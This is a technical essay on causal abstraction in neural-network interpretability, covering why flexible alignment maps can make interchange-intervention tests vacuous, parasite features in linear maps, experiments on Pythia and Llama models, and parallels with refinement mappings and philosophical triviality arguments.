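The spare neuron matters because its latent variable still holds the base's code after the exchange. If the nodes used every latent variable, exchanging them all would erase the base completely, and the network would give its ordinary answer for the source.

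When one inner node feeds into another, the two must sit in different layers, and the later layer must preserve what happened in the earlier one, including any intervention there. The proof relies on injectivity for this, but the second assumption covers only hidden states that inputs produce. An intervention leads to a state that no input produces, and the next layer might map two such states to the same one. The proof therefore also needs the layers to be injective on these states. The three algorithms for the equality task avoid this issue because their inner nodes fit in a single layer.

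As in the lookup proof for refinement mappings, the construction takes the right answers from the higher-level description and builds them into the map. In the XOR example, $\varphi^{-1}$ combines the source's $x_1$ with the base's $x_2$, and the network's output layer only reads $a$. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map requires perfect knowledge of the hidden states and of the network. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

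### How plausible the assumptions are

The set of possible inputs is countable for text, which consists of finite strings of symbols, and for digital images. In the equality task, as Sutter and colleagues set it up, the inputs are vectors of real numbers, so in theory the set is uncountable. A computer can represent only finitely many of these vectors, but it can also represent only finitely many hidden states, so the construction could run out of unvisited ones. With $n$ visited states and $k$ inner nodes in one layer, the construction uses at most $n^{k+1}$ hidden states, which is $10^{18}$ for a million inputs and two nodes. Sixteen neurons with 32 bits each have about $10^{154}$ possible states, far more than an experiment of that size needs.

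Injectivity looks much more doubtful, because many networks replace negative activations with zero, which destroys information, and a layer may be narrower than the one before it. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are injective with probability 1 when their weights are random. Their proof covers only untrained models and concerns the hidden states at all positions in the text taken together.

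Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the result to trained models and to the hidden state at the last position alone. They fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. For standard components with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different final hidden states rules out the first case. For example, the weights can make the model attend to the first place where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability 0 of giving both prompts the same final hidden state.

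Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step with a step size between 0 and 1 cannot map a region of weight space with positive volume to a set with zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains 0 after any finite number of training steps.

The proof does not rule out collisions built deliberately, for instance by giving two words exactly the same initial vector, and it does not cover rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions by comparing the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any layer of any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every item in the model's vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there either, nor when they stored the weights with only four or eight bits.

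For the small network trained on the equality task, Sutter and colleagues sampled 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, though some were close. In the third layer, the smallest distance between hidden states was about 0.0003 for inputs that agreed on both equalities, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one. Any difference, however small, is enough for the theorem, but a trained map may not be able to exploit such small differences.

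The hand-built network for the same task has a first layer that is not injective. The layer stores only the differences between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and between $x_3$ and $x_4$, so (A, A, B, B) and (D, D, B, B) both produce a hidden state of zeros. With (A, A, B, C) as the base, the "identity of first argument" algorithm gives different outputs for these two sources. With the first source, it copies A into the base, the first pair still matches, and the output is false. With the second, it copies D, neither pair matches, and the output is true. The network's hidden state is the same for both sources, so every exchange has the same result for both. No alignment map for this layer fits the algorithm, however complicated the map is, so the test detects that the layer has lost the identity of $x_1$.

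The third assumption often follows from the fifth. If a network gives some output on some input, with no tie for first place, then that output is reachable from every layer through the hidden states on that input. For a yes-or-no task in which both answers occur, the fifth assumption is therefore enough. The third assumption matters when an algorithm may produce an output under intervention that never occurs normally, or when the list of outputs is very long. A language model chooses among many thousands of words and word fragments using a hidden state with far fewer dimensions, so some words or fragments might never be able to rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

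The layers before that final choice are less of a worry. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study blocks of the form

$$x \mapsto x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN rescales a vector to a standard size and $f$ is any continuous function. Most modern language models consist of such blocks. Since LN keeps its result within bounds, $f$ can move $x$ only a limited distance. To reach a target $y$, we need a point with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side maps a large enough ball around $y$ into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is such a point. (This version of the argument uses the small constant that programmers add to LN to avoid dividing by zero.) A stack of these blocks can therefore produce any vector at its top, starting from a suitable hidden state at any lower level. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that the result can fail for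 common components without this wrapping, including simple two-layer networks.

The fourth assumption is easy for a large model to satisfy, since a layer may have thousands of neurons and most proposed algorithms have only a few nodes. An algorithm would violate it if its longest chain of dependent steps had more steps than the network has layers. If the network makes errors, a researcher can restrict the input set to the inputs it gets right, and the theorem then applies to that set.

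### Maps that read the input

Each $\varphi_\ell$ in the theorem takes only the hidden state of its own layer. Suppose we also let the map consult the network's input. There is then a separate invertible function $\varphi_x$ for each input $x$, and an exchange on a node $v$ gives

$$h' = \varphi_{x_b}^{-1}\big(\varphi_{x_s}(h_s)_v,\; \varphi_{x_b}(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $b$ stands for the base and $s$ for the source. We encode each hidden state with the function for its own input, and decode the result with the function for the base.

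Adapting the proof of Theorem 1 shows that such maps do not need injectivity, at least for algorithms whose inner nodes fit in one layer. We number the inputs and let $\varphi_x$ send the hidden state on input number $n$ to $(n, n, \dots, n)$. Two inputs with the same hidden state still receive different codes, because a different function encodes each. For a given base there are countably many mixed codes, and $\varphi_{x_b}^{-1}$ can send each one to its own hidden state with the required output, as before. The spare neuron is also unnecessary, because the choice of $\varphi_{x_b}$ identifies the base even if the exchange replaces every latent variable.

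In the hand-built equality network, let (A, A, B, B) be input 1 and (D, D, B, B) be input 2. Both inputs give the same hidden state of zeros, but its code is (1, 1, 1, 1) for input 1 and (2, 2, 2, 2) for input 2. If the first latent variable stands for $x_1$, the two exchanges produce different latent vectors, and we can send one to a hidden state that gives false and the other to one that gives true. The layer passes a test for storing $x_1$ although it has lost $x_1$, because the map supplies all the information about $x_1$.

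Denying the map $\varphi$ access to the input does not prevent this if the layer is injective and $\varphi$ is otherwise unrestricted. On an ordinary run, the hidden state then determines the input, so anything that can be computed from both can be computed from the hidden state alone. After an exchange, the spare latent variable still identifies the base. In the XOR example, the code $n$ is the number of the input. The maps in Theorem 1 already recover the input from the hidden state, which they can do because the layer is injective.

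Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into a working procedure for language models. The hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm starts at the first position and tries candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from a single layer of a small model, GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for prompts of twenty tokens. This requires the hidden states at every position. The last hidden state alone also determines the prompt, but how to recover the prompt from it efficiently remains an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the general point that injectivity ensures a single correct answer, but computing it efficiently is difficult. A map of limited size may therefore benefit from direct access to the input, because it would otherwise have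 to use its capacity for decoding.

The most general definitions of abstraction do not exclude input-reading maps. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible re-description of all a model's variables together satisfies the basic equation of causal abstraction, once one translates the interventions to match. Replacing the pair $(x, h)$ with $(x, \varphi_x(h))$ is one such re-description. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under corresponding interventions does not show where in the low-level model each high-level variable is represented. Only the further requirement that $\varphi$ treat each layer separately excludes input-reading maps.

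*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to using such a map in practice. To avoid searching by hand for where a language model stores a concept, it trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose the place afresh for each pair of prompts. Given the concept "country", the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", the hypernetwork might select the last part of "Vienna" and the word "Paris", along with a subspace of the hidden states at those positions. Replacing the base's values in that subspace with the source's should make the model continue with "France".

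The hypernetwork can base its choice on the model's hidden states for both prompts, in every layer. It therefore has more information than the input-reading map above, which encodes each hidden state without access to the other prompt. But it can only select positions and tilt a subspace, which has 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in the main experiments, and the exchange itself remains linear.

Sun and colleagues found that this much access already allowed a trivial solution. An intervention scores well on their benchmark if it changes the attribute it targets, such as a city's country, and leaves other attributes alone. The hypernetwork could do this without locating the concept, by comparing the target attribute it was given with the one queried in the base prompt. If they matched, it could intervene wherever that would change the output, and otherwise it could do nothing. To prevent this,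 they masked the part of the base prompt that reveals the queried attribute.

With the mask in place, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on the benchmark, against 76.0% for the previous best method. Sun and colleagues still worried that a powerful enough method might inject information into the model instead of finding it there, and one of their comparisons supports the concern. During training, the hypernetwork can blend hidden states from several positions, and a penalty is meant to push it towards matching single positions. When they set the penalty too high, the hypernetwork learned to blend all the hidden states and scored about 94% on the training version of the test, but it failed entirely once they forced it to match positions one to one.

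## What experiments found with flexible and restricted maps

Theorem 1 does not establish whether a suitable alignment map can be learned in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained maps of increasing flexibility and measured their IIA on new interventions. Some maps scored close to 100%, even for networks with random weights. A 2026 follow-up found that some linear maps also score highly for the wrong reasons.

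The 2025 experiments compare three kinds of map. With the identity map, a greedy search chooses which neurons stand for each node. The linear map multiplies the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network that one can always run backwards. In the usual design, each layer splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

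$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small ordinary networks. To undo the layer, one subtracts $G(a')$ from $b'$ to recover $b$, then subtracts $F(b)$ from $a'$ to recover $a$. This works even if $F$ and $G$ are not invertible. One can therefore make a RevNet more flexible by adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$, and it stays invertible.

### The equality task

The first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the hierarchical equality task on more than 99% of inputs. Each object was a vector of four random numbers. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others. As before, guessing would score about 50%.

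With linear maps, the results resembled those of the original experiments with distributed alignment search. IIA for the "both equality relations" and "left equality relation" algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude from this that the network computes the equalities early and has combined them by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

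IIA for the "identity of first argument" algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A follow-up experiment suggests that the RevNet failed because it was too small, rather than because a flexible map can reject this algorithm. Its IIA on the interventions used to train it did not exceed 0.55 with the full training set, but exceeded 0.99 with only 1,000 training samples. The hidden states seem to preserve the identity of $x_1$, but sometimes only through tiny differences. The RevNet could memorise a thousand cases but probably lacked the capacity to use such small differences across more than a million.

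Sutter and colleagues also tried a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. With the most flexible map, the best of five runs reached an IIA above 80% for the "both equality relations" algorithm in the first layer. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

### Language models that have not learned the task

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then continues "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner node, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The example is ABBA, so exchanging the node's value with that from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to "Kristi", whatever names the other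 sentence contains.

Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They intervened in the middle layer and reserved half of the latent variables for the inner node.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with all four. With random weights, IIA was essentially perfect at every size. The fully trained 31-million and 70-million models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

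The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer RevNet reached near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. RevNets with one or two layers did so only later in training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. Their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

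A low score can also result from a failed search. In five other training runs of the 410-million model, one model never learned the task, and another learned it, but the search found no alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failed search to the training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively. For the random 31-million model, the map's training error stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then fell suddenly, so a researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure.

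### How a network that fails can score near 100%

These results are compatible with the earlier argument that a network and an algorithm must agree on every input to align perfectly. That argument assumed that the test includes exchanges that change nothing, after which a failing network still gives its wrong answer. Without such exchanges, the network's errors need not lower its score.

An empty intervention exchanges no nodes at all. The general description of the method allows it, but the equality experiments did not use it. For the "both equality relations" algorithm, a third of the samples exchanged the first node, a third exchanged the second, and a third exchanged both. For the other two algorithms, every sample exchanged the single inner node. Sutter and colleagues do not state whether the language-model experiments included empty interventions, but the scores imply that there were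 few or none. If a fraction $q$ of the interventions is empty and the network's ordinary accuracy is $\alpha$, then

$$\text{IIA} \le 1 - q(1-\alpha).$$

For a network that is right half the time, making a quarter of the interventions empty would limit IIA to 87.5%.

Exchanging an input with itself also changes nothing. Suppose the XOR network from the earlier example leaves $a$ at 0 on all four inputs, so that it always outputs 0, which is correct for two of them. The neuron $m$ still identifies the input, so we can build the map as before and send each mixed code to a hidden state with the required value of $a$. All twelve exchanges between different inputs then succeed. The four exchanges of an input with itself succeed only for the two inputs the network gets right, so IIA is 14 out of 16. With $n$ inputs, exchanges of an input with itself make up only $1/n$ of all pairs, so a random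 sample from a large input set will hardly ever contain one.

In a language model that fails the task, an exchange can even correct a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly continues the example with "Kristi", and we replace the inner node's value with its value on another ABBA sentence. The node has the same value in both sentences, so the algorithm's answer remains "Juana". If the model now answers "Juana", the exchange counts as a success. But replacing a variable with an equal value should not have changed the model's answer, so the map has supplied a computation that the model does not perform on its own.

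Sutter and colleagues report each network's ordinary accuracy alongside its IIA, so their readers can see the discrepancy. Reporting IIA alone would hide it.

### Names the map has not seen

The main language-model experiments used new test sentences, but names in them could also appear in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names for training and testing. For the model with random weights, they could no longer find an alignment that worked on the test set. For the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably high.

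A plausible explanation for the difference is that a trained model has learned to copy names from its input, and a map can use this ability for any name. In a random model, nothing connects reading a name with producing it. To make such a model answer "Juana", a map has to find a hidden state that happens to make the later layers produce that name, and finding it doesn't help with a name that never occurred in training.

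The experiment covers one task and one model size, but it distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which the ordinary test set did not. It does not show that the trained model uses the proposed algorithm, because a map could generalise well by exploiting abilities that the model has but does not use in the way the algorithm describes.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Linear maps have remained common. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describe distributed alignment search as a search over linear subspaces. Unlike a large RevNet, a linear map can't memorise an arbitrary table of answers. But Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can still make a network appear to use a variable it does not use.

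One thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that exchanging the combined variable makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number.

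To see how, consider what happens when we exchange one latent variable under an invertible linear map. The new hidden state is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w.$$

The map measures the difference between source and base along a direction $r$, then moves the base along a direction $w$ in proportion to that difference. Invertibility requires only that $\langle r, w\rangle = 1$, so the map can read gender along $r$ and write verb number along $w$.

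Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is the gender neuron, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second coordinate controls the verb. It is −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, an exchange from "woman" into "man" adds 2 to both coordinates. The state moves from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the model writes "are".

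A rotation is more limited because $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction. If that direction is at 45 degrees to both axes, the same exchange moves the state only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3, the rotation would move the state from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model would again write "are".

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Their theorem concerns an algorithm whose inner node records whether the input has some property, and an invertible linear map. It has three stated conditions:

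1. **Steering.** There is a direction that controls the output. The network gives one answer when the hidden state's component along it is above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and the other when it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$.
2. **Discrimination.** There is a direction that separates the inputs. The component along it is above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ for inputs with the property and below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$ for the others.
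3. **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and

$$\frac{M + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \frac{D}{W}.$$

Here $D$ is the smallest distance from any ordinary hidden state to a steering threshold, and $M$ is the largest absolute value of any ordinary hidden state's component along the steering direction. $W$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

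The inequality in the third condition guarantees that a suitable amplification factor $k$ exists. Suppose the map moves the state $k$ units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. Inputs of different classes differ by more than $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and $k$ must be large enough to turn that difference into a movement of $M + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, which is enough to carry any state across a threshold. Inputs of the same class differ by at most $W$, and $k$ must be small enough that this difference does not push a state across a threshold.

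None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. The proof also needs the network to already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a condition the list omits. An exchange within a class does not change the output, so the output after the exchange is correct only if it was correct before.

A second theorem covers rotations. Since a rotation can't amplify the difference, the theorem requires $\delta_{\text{disc}} > M + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ and limits how much inputs of the same class may vary along both directions.

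### Gender and verb number

The first test of this idea used pythia-1b, a larger Pythia model that handles gender and number agreement competently. The made-up rule was that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so the model should write "is" for both men and women.

Sutter and colleagues compared a rotation with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. Both exchange a single latent variable. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 more. When the two subjects had the same gender, the maps were trained to produce no change, although under the made-up rule an exchange between two women should produce a plural verb. The test therefore measures only whether changing the gender changes the number, not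 whether the model follows the whole rule.

The rotation had some effect, and the more flexible map had a stronger one. To see how it worked, Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states to points throughout the two-dimensional latent space and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, and singular and plural outputs along the perpendicular one. When they repeated this for genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

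Two other models gave different results. Each score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an exchange raises the odds of the required verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the more flexible map, or factors of about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.53 with a rotation and 2.46 with the more flexible map, so the rotation did just as well. One possible explanation is that rotations find parasite features in this model too, but Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

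A further test used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map learned to use the topic, entertainment or food, to control whether Llama 3.1 8B labelled the sentiment positive or negative. The training and test sentences shared none of these nouns or adjectives, yet exchanges between topics still made the required label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Testing on unseen words therefore does not reveal the problem with this map, as it did with the maps for random models. "Concert" and "movie" probably lie on the same side of a direction that the model has learned, so a map that uses this direction also works on new words.

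### Carrying the one

It is implausible that gender determines verb number. The second main test concerned a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition, which a published benchmark for interpretability methods had included. People carry a one when the last digits sum to more than 9, and the proposed algorithm stores this carry in an inner node. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. Replacing the carry with its value for 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer to 81.

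Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of such problems, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs, and it controlled the answer with high accuracy. In layer 20, where the map worked best, its latent space had the same structure as in the gender test. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without one, and the perpendicular diagonal controlled whether the answer rose or fell by 10.

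They then checked whether the model needed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Removing it from the hidden state reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, or about three more errors per thousand problems. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a reported variation of 0.13 points. The drop was slightly larger than for a typical random subspace, but the map's subspace hardly seems necessary for addition, even though it is sufficient to control the answer.

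Sutter and colleagues call the result strong but not conclusive evidence, because other research has found that language models can compensate for the removal of a component. The model may therefore have been using the subspace even if accuracy fell only slightly.

A variation of the test may be more persuasive. Maps were trained using the same separation between problems with and without a carry, but to change the answer by $n$ instead of 10, for every $n$ from 1 to 9. All of them reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one gives no reason to change a sum by 3, so these variables are artificial. Because maps succeed just as easily with them, the map's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model stores a carry.

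### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already debated a similar problem, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called "interpretability illusions" in a 2024 paper. In their account, an intervention can act on a mixture of two directions in the network's activations. One direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other is dormant, meaning that it affects the output but does not normally vary. Swapping in the mixture's value from another input activates the dormant direction, which makes the network appear to use the first one.

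They considered such interventions unfaithful for using the network's null space, the directions that have no effect on later layers. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that using the null space does not by itself make an intervention unfaithful, because a real variable can overlap with it. Suppose an earlier layer writes a variable to the first of two neurons, and the next layer reads only their sum. It is natural to look for the variable along the first neuron's axis, but part of that axis lies in the direction (1, −1), which has no effect on the next layer because moving along it leaves the sum unchanged. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, co-wrote both papers.

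Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions as a special case of parasite features but raise a different objection, that a parasite is unfaithful because it combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally unrelated. The discriminative direction may still encode something the network uses for other purposes, such as gender, which is useful for choosing pronouns. The steering direction may be active in ordinary use, and the two directions need not be perpendicular. Wu and colleagues do not answer this objection, because their reply concerns only the use of the null space.

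The new criterion is harder to apply, however, because Sutter and colleagues define "causally unrelated" only informally. They offer two signs of it: the directions represent unrelated concepts in the training data, or moving along one does not affect the decision boundary set by the other. They do not claim that either sign is necessary. The first sign is convincing for gender and verb number. A carry and a change of 10 are related concepts, so the case for calling their directions causally unrelated depends on the shape of the latent space, the ablation and the maps for other values of $n$.

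### What a linear restriction buys

The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks trained to use a known algorithm. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues used a task with six objects, whose correct answer is the truth value of

$$(E_1 \land E_2) \lor (E_2 \land E_3),$$

where $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the statements that the first, second and third pairs match. The "And-Or-And" algorithm stores the two bracketed results. The "And-Or" algorithm stores $E_2$ and $E_1 \lor E_3$, then checks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the inner nodes of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. They then searched both networks for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

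| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | nearly 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while the RevNets could not distinguish the two algorithms. But the training method placed each inner node in a fixed group of neurons, so the encoding was linear by design. A network that learns without this guidance may store its variables differently, so a low linear score for such a network is inconclusive, as in the third layer of the equality network.

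A high score with a linear map is more informative than a high score with a RevNet, because a linear map has much less freedom to produce the right answers itself. However, a high linear score still does not rule out a parasite feature. Restricting the map further, to rotations, makes parasite features harder to produce but does not rule them out, and it may also exclude the map needed for a real variable.

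The carry test does not settle whether Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry. Rotations did not find one, and the more flexible map seems to have found a parasite. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model may still store a carry in a non-linear form. Researchers could look for one with a RevNet, but a high score would not show whether the model uses that carry or the map constructed it.

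## Does the soundness condition carry over to alignment maps?

Verifiers have a rule for which variables they may add in order to find a refinement mapping. Researchers who search for alignment maps have no agreed rule of this kind, and one might hope to borrow the verifiers' rule by arguing as follows:

1. Unsound auxiliary variables can make refinement vacuous.
2. Unrestricted alignment maps make causal abstraction vacuous.
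3. So unrestricted alignment maps must break some counterpart of the soundness condition, and enforcing that counterpart would repair the test.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because two tests can become vacuous for different reasons. The conclusion could still be right. Neither Lamport and Merz nor Sutter and colleagues compare their results with the other field's, so the argument above is a reconstruction, as are the four replies below, except where a source is cited.

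### Normal runs stay the same

To apply the soundness condition literally, we can treat a network as a state machine that computes one layer per step. We add a variable $z$ that is blank until the network has computed the hidden state $h$, and then holds $\varphi(h)$. The history rule permits this because each new requirement is an equation that computes $z$ from the network's own variables. Hiding $z$ gives back exactly the original runs. This is true for every function $\varphi$, so the literal condition excludes none of them, including the lookup table that fitted arbitrary algorithms to the XOR network, functions that read the input, and functions that aren't invertible.

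Replacing $h$ with $z$, instead of adding $z$ beside it, makes no difference if $\varphi$ is invertible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* describes such a replacement for a whole causal model. If $F$ stands for all the model's mechanisms and $T$ for the re-description, the new mechanisms are

$$F^T = T \circ F \circ T^{-1}.$$

The new model's mechanisms translate a state back into the old description, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result into the new description. Each solution of the old model corresponds to exactly one solution of the new model.

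### Writing latent variables back

In a normal run, the network never uses $z$. During an interchange intervention, the researcher changes $z$, and $\varphi^{-1}$ converts the result into a hidden state from which the network continues. Information now flows from the added variable into the real system, which the rule for ghost code forbids. In the XOR example, $\varphi^{-1}$ sets the neuron $a$ to 0 when given the code (3, 2), and the output layer then reads that value. This looks like the violation that the argument depends on.

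An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how much can happen during this write-back. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing reads $D_1$. But we can re-describe the two variables invertibly as

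$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = (D_1 = D_2),$$

and $B_2$ then records whether the second pair matches. In the new description, the circuit is the "both equality relations" algorithm. To set $B_1$ to false, a researcher must set $D_1$ to false and also change how the circuit computes $D_2$, so that $D_2$ is true exactly when $x_3$ and $x_4$ differ. Only the change to $D_2$ affects the output.

However, a ban on writing back would also rule out interventions that nobody disputes. The rotation used to locate the first input in the network for logical "and" writes its result back, and so does the identity map, which overwrites a neuron. Without any such intervention, a researcher can only observe normal runs, where all correct algorithms give the same output.

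The verifiers' condition does not require the ban either, since prophecy variables are sound even though they control real actions. Suppose the specified system includes both the network and an experimenter who may overwrite $h$ with any vector. Adding $z = \varphi(h)$ to this system is also sound. Because $\varphi$ is invertible, every change to $z$ is a change to $h$ that the experimenter could already make, so no run appears or disappears. The soundness condition does not restrict how much $\varphi^{-1}$ computes when mapping $z$ back to $h$, which is where a rotation and a lookup table differ.

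### States that no run reaches

A refinement mapping has to work only on reachable states, so verifiers can ignore what it does to any others.

Most of the evidence in causal abstraction comes from the kind of states that verifiers ignore. In the XOR example, the choice between algorithms depends entirely on the twelve hidden states assigned to mixed codes. The proof of Theorem 1 also gets the right outputs by choosing $\varphi^{-1}$ freely on mixed codes, separately from its values on ordinary ones.

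Testing only states that are reachable in the verifiers' sense would remove this freedom, but it would also remove the evidence that interventions provide. A network's complete state includes both its input $x$ and $h$, and in every normal run $h = f(x)$. Any intervention that changes $h$ but not $x$ therefore creates an unreachable complete state, whichever map the researcher uses, so the only interventions left would be those that change nothing.

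The two fields also differ in what they fix in advance. A verifier settles the lower-level specification before looking for a mapping. In causal abstraction, the map also determines the experiments, because "exchange $v_1$" alters different numbers in the network under different maps. Someone who searches over a large class of maps is therefore also choosing the experiments that test the map. Geiger and colleagues likewise connect which translations to allow with which operations on the network may count as evidence.

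### The closer parallel is completeness

Theorem 1 resembles the completeness theorem for refinement mappings more than any failure of soundness. Under the completeness theorem, if verifiers may add any sound auxiliary variables, a refinement mapping exists exactly when the higher-level specification allows all the visible behaviour of the lower-level one. Similarly, if researchers may use any invertible alignment map and Theorem 1's other assumptions hold, a perfect alignment exists exactly when the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

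The argument at the start of this section therefore uses "vacuous" for two different failures. When a verifier added to a counter a variable that could not exceed 3, the resulting proof led to the false conclusion that the counter never exceeds 3. Theorem 1 leads to no such false conclusion, because the map it describes exists and the network gives the predicted outputs when someone intervenes through that map. But such a map exists for every network that gives the right answers and meets the theorem's assumptions, so its existence gives no information about how a particular network computes those answers.

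This is harmless in verification, where the claim is about visible behaviour. But interpretability claims are about the internal variables themselves, so a claim such as "this model carries the one" can be false even if the model gets every sum right.

One part of the soundness condition carries over. A test that leaves out exchanges that change nothing doesn't cover the network's ordinary runs, so it can lead to a false conclusion about behaviour. A proof with an unsound variable can go wrong in the same way, because it doesn't cover the runs that the variable has removed. Including the exchanges that change nothing fixes the problem in the test, but it only restores the requirement that the outputs agree.

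### The rock and the automaton

The triviality arguments in the philosophy of mind also rely on mappings that are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues attribute the best-known ones to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), and trace an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss. The arguments target the simple mapping criterion for implementation and use models of computation whose state has no parts.

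Suppose a simple automaton goes through the states A, B and A, while a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If we map $r_1$ and $r_3$ to A and $r_2$ to B, the rock's transitions match the automaton's. The same method works for any sequence, so the rock would implement every automaton of this kind. The mapping is a table indexed by time, much like the one in the lookup proof for refinement mappings. That proof avoids the absurd result because it also requires the visible behaviour to match, whereas the rock has no outputs to compare.

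David Chalmers replied that the automaton's state should have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror those in the automaton. The table for the rock does not meet this standard, because it covers only what happened, not what would have happened under other conditions.

Causal abstraction makes such a requirement precise. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Theorem 1 as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem concerns a relation that already includes separate blocks of variables and the effects of interventions, which were supposed to prevent triviality.

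Geiger and colleagues consider restricting the maps by appealing to "natural" properties or to an independent theory of what internal states represent. Either restriction would need support from outside the interventionist account of explanation, on which explaining something means knowing what would happen if one changed its causes. By that standard even a contrived map is faultless, since it offers perfect control of the network in the algorithm's terms. They also compare the theorem with "internal model principles", according to which any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. Researchers often present these results as good news, but the results do not restrict the mapping either.

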